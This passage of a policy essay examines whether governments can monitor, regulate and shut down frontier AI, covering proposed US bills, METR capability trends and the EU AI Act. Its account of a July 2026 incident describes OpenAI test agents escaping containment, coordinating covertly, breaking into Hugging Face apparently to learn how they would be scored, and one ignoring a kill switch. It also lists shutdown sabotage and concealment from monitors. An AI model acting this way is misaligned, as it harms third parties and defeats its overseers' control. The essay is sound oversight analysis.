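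The penalty for reporting late is at most $1 million a day. For a report 26 days late, that is at most $26 million, or about 0.5% of the $5 billion in revenue over three years that helps put a developer in the bill's top tier. A company might care more about the embarrassment of reporting late than about a fine of that size.

The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Large developers are those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own published safety plan, though a company with a weak plan could pass.

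Whether the plan is good enough is the more important question, but it would be assessed only for developers in the top tier, which also requires at least $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and accept a report from it at least every six months. The government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't revise it first. The verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry, even though the developer would hire it. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have worked under similar arrangements with mixed results. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers stay independent.

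The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power and revenue but not lower them. This seems like a mistake to me, because the Under Secretary couldn't lower the thresholds if developers found ways around them or if they became outdated.

If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the law might not cover those models, and the official in charge would have to go back to Congress.

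The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite by Trahan that would expand incident reporting, and that she may advance without Obernolte. The July text would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on the subjects it covers. The new outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Either version would have to be reintroduced in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

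Australia has also moved towards compulsory reporting, though perhaps less far than the headlines suggest. The government accepted a recommendation that it "consider" compulsory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled. The government published the 18 recommendations of its review but not the findings.

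### Can outside evaluators close the gap?

An optimist can accept all of this and still think the problem is solvable. Public institutes can hire experts who write their own tests. Developers can also take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and see its unreleased models and records. Together, they could learn most of what the developer knows without waiting for the developer to send it to them.

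I think this is partly right, but the Medicare case shows how much an embedded evaluator would depend on the developer's own equipment. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. The company's AI models help read the data. An expert with only a login wouldn't have found the Medicare access by browsing.

Evaluators don't have to read everything, however. Financial auditors check that a company's controls work and then examine a sample of receipts. An embedded evaluator could do the same with OpenAI's new alarm, for instance by staging a harmless violation and timing how long the company takes to notice. That seems much more manageable, and it would have addressed the 54-day delay, which reporting deadlines can't shorten.

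The usual reply is that most of this access is voluntary. A developer can choose which models evaluators see and can later withdraw access, and a government most needs access when a company would rather refuse. Federal reviews in the United States are still voluntary. The European Union is the main exception because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

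The companies may not be the biggest obstacle to making access compulsory elsewhere. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome compulsory incident reporting. Companies sometimes support a rule because they expect to help write it, or because it would replace stricter ones, so this support may not last once the details are worked out. For now, an American developer can generally refuse to give federal evaluators access to an unreleased model.

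## Whether law can keep up with the speed of AI

Even a government that knows exactly what a developer is doing needs legal authority to intervene, and creating that authority takes time. Technology changes faster than the rules for it, which writers on technology policy call the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book, before it was common in discussions of AI.

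David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why it is hard to legislate early. When a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge still thought some control was possible, and he recommended decisions that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less harm. By that standard, a licence that expires after two years is a fairly good idea, and publishing a dangerous model's weights is a very bad one because it can't be undone.

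### Growth during the delay

If AI capability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months from first draft until it applies, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time. For a law that takes two years (*L* = 24), the factor is about 11 if *d* is 7 and 64 if *d* is 4.

Both values of d come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the subject, reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the figure of four months.

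Halving d to 3.5 months would square the two-year growth factor, raising it from about 11 to about 116. This matters because d may be shrinking. After studying Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explains most of the change. Outsiders can't check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's benchmark index also isn't a time horizon, so the speedup doesn't necessarily mean that d has halved.

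Legislators can't change the doubling time, d, but they have some control over L, the time it takes to pass a law. If d is four months, passing a law in one year instead of two cuts the growth during that time from 64 times to 8 times. To keep growth below a single doubling, they would have to pass the law in under four months, which few parliaments manage for anything controversial.

The calculation measures how much the technology changed while the legislature was working, not how out of date the law is. A rule that lists particular products or capabilities may be obsolete by the day it starts to apply, but a ban on breaking into other people's computers works the same way however capable the intruder is.

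### What a time horizon leaves out

To estimate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from task length. The hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure doesn't mean an agent works unsupervised for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever an experienced employee does in that time. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work because a computer can score the results. The people METR times are skilled but new to the task, more like freelancers than established staff.

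The harm a law has to deal with depends on how capable an AI system is, but also on how many people use it and what they let it do. New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools in 2021, which was the first in the country according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The best language models then had time horizons of a few seconds, but an employer didn't need a better model to discriminate against applicants.

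The success rate that matters also depends on the use, so 50% isn't always the right standard. A criminal who can try a thousand times may be happy with 1%, while a hospital needs close to 100%.

The measurements are also less exact than they look in the charts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth calculation should be little affected, because it uses only the doubling time. But the post is only days old, AI wrote nearly all of its code, and the blogger couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time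 too.

Results from real work are lower than benchmark results. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By then, METR's benchmark estimates had passed 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He may be right, but OpenAI's figure had doubled from 23% in March. A lawmaker who concluded in spring that agents usually fail at such tasks would have needed to reconsider by autumn.

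### The AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. The table shows these dates beside METR's estimates for leading models.

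| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Months since proposal | Leading model and its 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | GPT-3, about 9 seconds |
| March 2023 | Legislators are still negotiating | 23 | GPT-4, about 4 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 | GPT-5, just over 2 hours |
| February 2026 | Commission can't yet enforce those duties | 58 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours |
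| August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin | 64 | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-5 come from METR's original set of tasks, and the others from the larger set it adopted in January 2026. METR (2026) found that its new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the figures are roughly comparable. METR calls estimates above 16 hours on the larger set unreliable, so Claude Opus 4.6 is a safer endpoint than Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported on METR's newer evaluations, which include much longer tasks. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every four to five months, which is between the two values of d used above.

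The Act has run into trouble partly because AI is developing so quickly. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, so the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, fell in a grey area for enforcement. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said of the Act that "when we adopted it, we couldn't even conceive" of what AI can do now.

But the longest delay had much more to do with late technical standards and worries about European competitiveness than with the speed of AI. The duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, were due to start in August 2026. With less than a week to go, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. Legislators understood these uses reasonably well in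 2021, and the uses have changed far less since then than frontier models have.

### How much of the delay is about speed

*As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Satariano and Kang, described similar trouble nearly everywhere. Based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, it reported that the gap between policymaking and technology is one of the widest ever. Interviews are good evidence of what insiders believe, but they can't establish whether the gap is wider than it was for railways or the internet.

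The article, which The Indian Express republished, also contains considerable evidence that speed isn't the main obstacle. In April, Representative Lori Trahan read that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. She crossed the House floor that day to find Jay Obernolte, and the two quickly drafted a bill on safety testing. Some colleagues then wanted to wait until after the midterm elections, others didn't want to restrict an industry that Trump wanted to leave alone, and lobbyists were active throughout. Five months later, no vote was in sight. Around the same time, Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry was asking for rules while Trump and Congress were in no hurry.

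So Congress could draft reasonably quickly but chose not to finish, which looks more like unwillingness than inability. Still, the pace of AI makes hesitation more harmful. A year of waiting allows about threefold growth if the doubling time d is 7 months, and eightfold growth if it is 4 months.

### Old laws and delegated standards

A law can be broad enough to cover technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1991 Congress restricted phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days later, on 8 February, that cloned voices count as artificial under the 1991 law. The ruling made such calls illegal in most cases unless the recipient had agreed to receive them.

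The FCC acted about as fast as a government can, and it had advantages that a regulator of frontier AI might lack. It had been studying AI and robocalls since the previous November, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the callers.

A broad duty can also leave companies unsure what to do, so legislators often ask technical experts to fill in the details. For high-risk systems, the AI Act relies on European standards bodies to write standards that companies can follow to show they comply. Those bodies ran late, so delegating the details moved some of the delay from parliament to committees.

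A deadline might help. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle germs already work under a similar system. Officials could also assign a new model to an existing level without waiting for a new law. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow to about 2.8 times its starting level in those six months. The six months would also start only after Congress passed the framework, and the other bills are stuck at that step.

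### What the Supreme Court has changed

American agencies used to have more freedom to adapt old laws. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and the agency could revise its reading as circumstances changed. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and once the Supreme Court has settled on a meaning, only Congress can change it.

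The FCC's ruling on cloned voices is now easier to challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a company sued over cloned-voice calls could ask a judge to reject that reading. A similar problem could arise if a bill penalised "loss of control" without defining it or saying who should. A court would eventually have to choose a definition, perhaps years after the incident and with less technical help than an agency would have.

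Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, within limits that courts will check. But Congress has to foresee which terms will need updating and trust whoever will update them.

Trust became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The reasoning covers most agencies that exercise executive power, although the Federal Reserve may be an exception. Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protection against such firings is now in doubt. Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas has proposed that commission as the model for an AI regulator.

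Supporters of the ruling can argue that it increases democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. It also doesn't necessarily slow agencies down, because a president who wanted strict AI rules could now get them more quickly. But an agency's policy may reverse after each election, and a Congress that distrusts the current president has less reason to give his appointees wide discretion. If Congress writes the details into the law instead, it will have to pass another law whenever they become outdated.

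### Automatic rules and emergency powers

Kornbluh, who wants binding rules for AI companies, accepts that agencies have become less reliable and proposes tighter constraints on them. Her suggestions include default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. As a precedent, she cites a 1984 law in which Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, companies would no longer be allowed to bury untreated waste that still had no standard. Companies that needed landfill therefore had a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last set that month.

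The equivalent for AI might forbid the release of models above some hazard level until the standards for them exist. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish the standards. But the legislature can always delay or repeal the rule. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties just days before their fixed starting date. A rule that stopped every leading company from releasing its next model would face far more pressure for change than one about landfill. Some of that pressure would be reasonable, because the rule would also block models that turned out to be safe.

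Emergency powers let a president act within days without going through the legislature, but the next president can undo the action just as fast. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

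Emergency powers also help only after someone notices the emergency, so they would have made no difference during the 54 days before OpenAI discovered that its agent had visited the Medicare portal.

### Regulators who use AI

A more hopeful reply is that governments can speed up too, by using the same technology as developers. If their tools improve as fast as the models they supervise, the gap between law and AI need not keep growing.

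AI could speed up the drafting and analysis of laws, but the time needed for everything else limits the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year law involves 8 months of drafting and analysis and 16 months of hearings, negotiation and waiting. If AI did all the drafting and analysis instantly, L would fall from 24 to 16. With d at 4, growth during the delay would fall from 64 times to 16. That is a big improvement, but legislators would still be far behind, and it would be unwise to save more time by skipping the hearings.

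AI should be more useful for supervision, where officials have huge numbers of records to read and tests to run. OpenAI already needs its models to search its own logs. But officials would have to check the results carefully. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within weeks some of them told CNN that it had made up studies. Newer models are better, but they still seem weak at some of the judgment a regulator needs. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. For now, a testing agency could use AI to run many more tests, but it would still need people to decide what to test for.

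It would also need a much larger budget. Kornbluh puts the annual budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. The centre's annual budget would cover one such researcher's AI use for about 435 days. As long as the strongest models are commercial products, the centre would also be buying them from the companies it is supposed to test.

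## Whether a government can stop an AI system

The last part of the control loop is intervention, and the American government has already intervened against a leading AI company. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune at 12:25 a.m. the next day that the company had disabled access for everyone, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Commerce Department used export controls, so it didn't need an AI law.

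It is less clear whether the order was a good one. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. But the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company promised to look for security risks, cooperate on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

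The order kept customers from using the models, but it didn't necessarily stop the models from running. Anthropic's American staff could presumably have continued using them inside the company. A month later, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into another company's systems, and an order of this kind wouldn't have stopped them.

### Where a state can act

A state can intervene long before an AI system does any harm, or long after.

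| Point | What a state can do | What this can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict who may buy the most advanced ones | Growth in large-scale training and use, over several years | Work on chips that buyers already have |
| Data centres | License them, inspect them or cut off their power | Large training runs and mass use within its borders | Small sites and sites abroad |
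| Training | Require permission or order a pause | A dangerous model before it exists | Use of models that already exist |
| Release | Require tests, limit customers or forbid publication | Public access to a new model | Use inside the developer |
| Operation | Order the operator to restrict a system or switch it off | Copies which that operator runs | Copies that other people run |
| Liability | Sue, fine or prosecute | Carelessness by companies that fear the cost | Harm already under way, and people beyond the courts' reach |

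Early intervention covers more systems, but officials have to act before they know what harm a system would do, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma.

American officials have tried to intervene at several of these points in 2026. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, including models still in training, if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios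 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and tried to keep them off the internet, but they got online and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that, according to an independent assessment by METR, more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

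Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It was flagged by the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from daily noise. Staff then removed the agents and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no sign of tampering with public models. By then the company had informed law enforcement but still didn't know whose agents they were.

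OpenAI found out three days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, which had by then spent six days breaking into OpenAI's own networks. The staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, and the company announced the link on 21 July. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model that was mainly responsible.

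Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't appreciate what the agents had been doing. Senator Josh Hawley claims that OpenAI knew of the agents' "rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. METR's assessment didn't cover when OpenAI became aware of this behavior, so it can't settle the dispute.

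Public authorities did not stop any of this. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the breach only after the FBI had heard about it. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. OpenAI had stopped the tests by then.

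On 16 July, even a government that could shut down any AI system in the country would have struggled to do much more, because it wouldn't have known which company to call. Hugging Face could protect its own computers without knowing who the attacker was, but it couldn't switch off agents running on someone else's.

The authorities have been more active since. Hawley opened an investigation in September, and California subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but made only 27 public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News. No court has yet tested the allegation.

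A criminal case looks less likely, because hacking prosecutions usually depend on intent and nobody seems to have designed these models to attack other companies. When Boston 25 News published *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes.

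### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut their AI systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no direct access to a developer's servers.

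The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The operator must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of one. Four kinds of event count:

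- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, which means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

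After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from blocking some accounts to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and officials could inspect its premises to confirm that it had obeyed. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would be denied, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

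The bill's supporters argue that no current law ensures that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts the bill would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion straight away, and warns that companies might do only the minimum the rules require. The July timeline supports his first point, because the agents were in and out of Hugging Face before anyone knew whose they were. His second point applies to most safety rules, and is a better argument for strict rules than for having none. The bill can be criticised on this point because it doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown.

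### Would the Act have covered the breach?

As written, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill probably would not cover the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two gaps in the definitions. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to other people, but the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only.

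A lawyer for the government could answer the first objection. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents inside another company's servers are clearly outside one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could say that its agents were still working on their test questions, even if they went about it badly.

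The second objection is harder to answer. A company is covered if it sells "such technology" and earned $500 million from it, and an internal research model earns nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part in the breach, but it can't have earned anything in 2025 if it went on sale in 2026. If each model counts separately, the revenue test exempts nearly every new model. One that goes on sale in March 2027 couldn't be covered before January 2028, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it.

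Homeland Security could fix some of this. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that, so it could count a whole family of models as one technology. But the bill does not similarly require the department to update the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

The Act would have added little in July even if it had applied. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after it voluntarily went public. An emergency order can be issued only after an incident "has occurred", and OpenAI was already stopping the tests.

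If unauthorised internet access had counted as an incident, the May warning would have led to a report reaching Homeland Security by about mid-June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in May were in training, so the exclusion for testing might not have applied, but the commercial criteria would still have exempted the company. A better bill would cover internal models and require companies to report small escapes, which may be the only warning officials get.

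As of 26 November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the Congress ended in January. He is about to join the House Democratic leadership, so he is well placed to try again afterwards.

### The cost of disobeying

The Act would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order would be about 11% of that daily revenue. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, which would put the same penalty at about 10% of its daily revenue.

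If the system brought in more than $20 million a day after running costs, the company would lose more by obeying the order than by paying the fine. It would also have some time before it had to pay, because Homeland Security must first give notice and the chance of a hearing. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who defied the court could face jail for contempt. In June, Anthropic obeyed an order within hours under export-control laws that allow up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An executive might take the threat of prison much more seriously than a fine that the company would pay.

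The European Union can impose larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.95 billion. An American company would have to defy a shutdown order for 98 days before its penalties exceeded that amount. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

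These powers took effect only in August 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have used them yet to fine a provider or remove a model. It may be slow when it does. Under a separate law on online platforms, it opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later.

National regulators in Europe have moved faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. ChatGPT kept running elsewhere. Control over a market gives a government some bargaining power with a developer, but it doesn't let the government shut down a model running in a laboratory in California.

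### Who could do without the system

A legal power to order a shutdown works only if the company can carry it out. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent didn't respond when staff activated a "kill switch". OpenAI paused the training anyway. The report is weak evidence because it's a single sentence in the trade press, without details. A company that runs a model on its own machines can normally cut them off if gentler methods fail.

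A shutdown can also be lawful and technically easy but do more damage than the problem it was meant to solve. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that depend on a frontier model. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which suggests the possible scale of the damage. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The outage was accidental, but it would have been just as disruptive to hospitals if a government had ordered it.

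Fable and Mythos were new in June, so few customers had probably built much around them, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. In a few years, a similar order might affect software that a bank uses to check payments or an army uses to plan supplies. Officials might hesitate to issue one even if the danger was serious, and the developer would know that.

The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version is a good substitute unless the whole family of models has the same fault. Switching to a competitor might not work either, because a few companies supply most of the market and they may have little spare computing power. Hospitals already practise working through power cuts, and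 they could also practise working without AI. Such preparation by customers would make a shutdown order easier to give.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Every shutdown power described so far depends on finding an operator who can comply. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can become an operator, and the developer can't shut down their copies. These operators can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Even if a later law banned using the model, the copies would still exist.

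In the best-known example, Meta lost control of a model's weights by accident. In February 2023 it gave approved researchers access to a language model called LLaMA, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it was too late. The weights of even a very large model can fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, since a trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. A thief or foreign intelligence service that stole such a file from a company would escape the same controls as someone who had downloaded it legally, and would probably not report incidents.

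Most of the intervention points in the table do little about a copied model. It's too late to regulate its training or release. An operating order works only against operators officials can identify, and a lawsuit works only against people within reach of a court. Restrictions on chips and data centres still have some effect, because a copied model needs computers to run. States can also make casual use harder by ordering websites to remove the files and cloud companies not to run them.

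The Kill Switch Act hardly covers open-weights models. A developer that only publishes weights might not offer a hosted service or earn $500 million from the model, so it could fail the coverage tests. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers release weights when it updated those tests, but the department couldn't give a developer control over other people's computers. A state that wants to stop a dangerous open-weights model would therefore need to act before the weights are published.

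One drawback of a blanket ban on publishing model weights is that defenders would lose access to them too. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models in July, the models' safeguards couldn't tell defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from China, on their own machines. They reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work they say would usually have taken days. This is a reason to judge models by what they can do, and perhaps to accept the risk of publishing most of them, but a mistaken release would still be just as hard to reverse.

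### How far physical control goes

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that physical infrastructure gives states a decisive hold over AI. Officials can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data can be copied and ideas leak. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. On this view, a government that controls the chips and the power supply can stop a model without understanding it.

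The July breach fits that view quite well. The agents acted on other companies' computers, but the models ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them there. The scale of the attack mattered too. METR concluded that the agents achieved things they probably couldn't have done alone, because they shared information and ran experiments for the group. Someone with a stolen copy of a model and one server couldn't easily run 700 agents at once.

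The opposing view is that governments' hold on AI weakens every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $12.5 million in two years and $1.6 million in four, even if chip prices didn't fall. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would miss the cheaper versions unless officials lowered it. OpenAI expects that open models will soon have abilities comparable to those of the July agents.

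Most of the disagreement is about how many copies of an AI system it takes to do serious harm. A campaign that needs thousands of agents working for weeks also needs a data centre or many smaller machines, and a state has a fair chance of finding them and cutting off the power. If one copy on a few servers is enough, for instance to help somebody make a biological weapon, control over data centres won't stop it. The state would then have to rely on preventing the release, guarding laboratory materials and catching the person.

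## Whether companies can escape or outbargain the state

In June 2026 the American government got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so it has some power over AI companies. A company can weaken that power by influencing the rules through lobbying, campaign money and expertise that officials lack. It can also make itself indispensable, so that officials who could punish it choose not to because the government depends on it. In a more extreme case, a company could have enough force of its own to resist the state even if the state used all its power.

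There is plenty of evidence that AI companies influence rules and some evidence that governments have come to rely on them. Nothing suggests that any AI company could resist the American state by force today.

### Campaign money and lobbying

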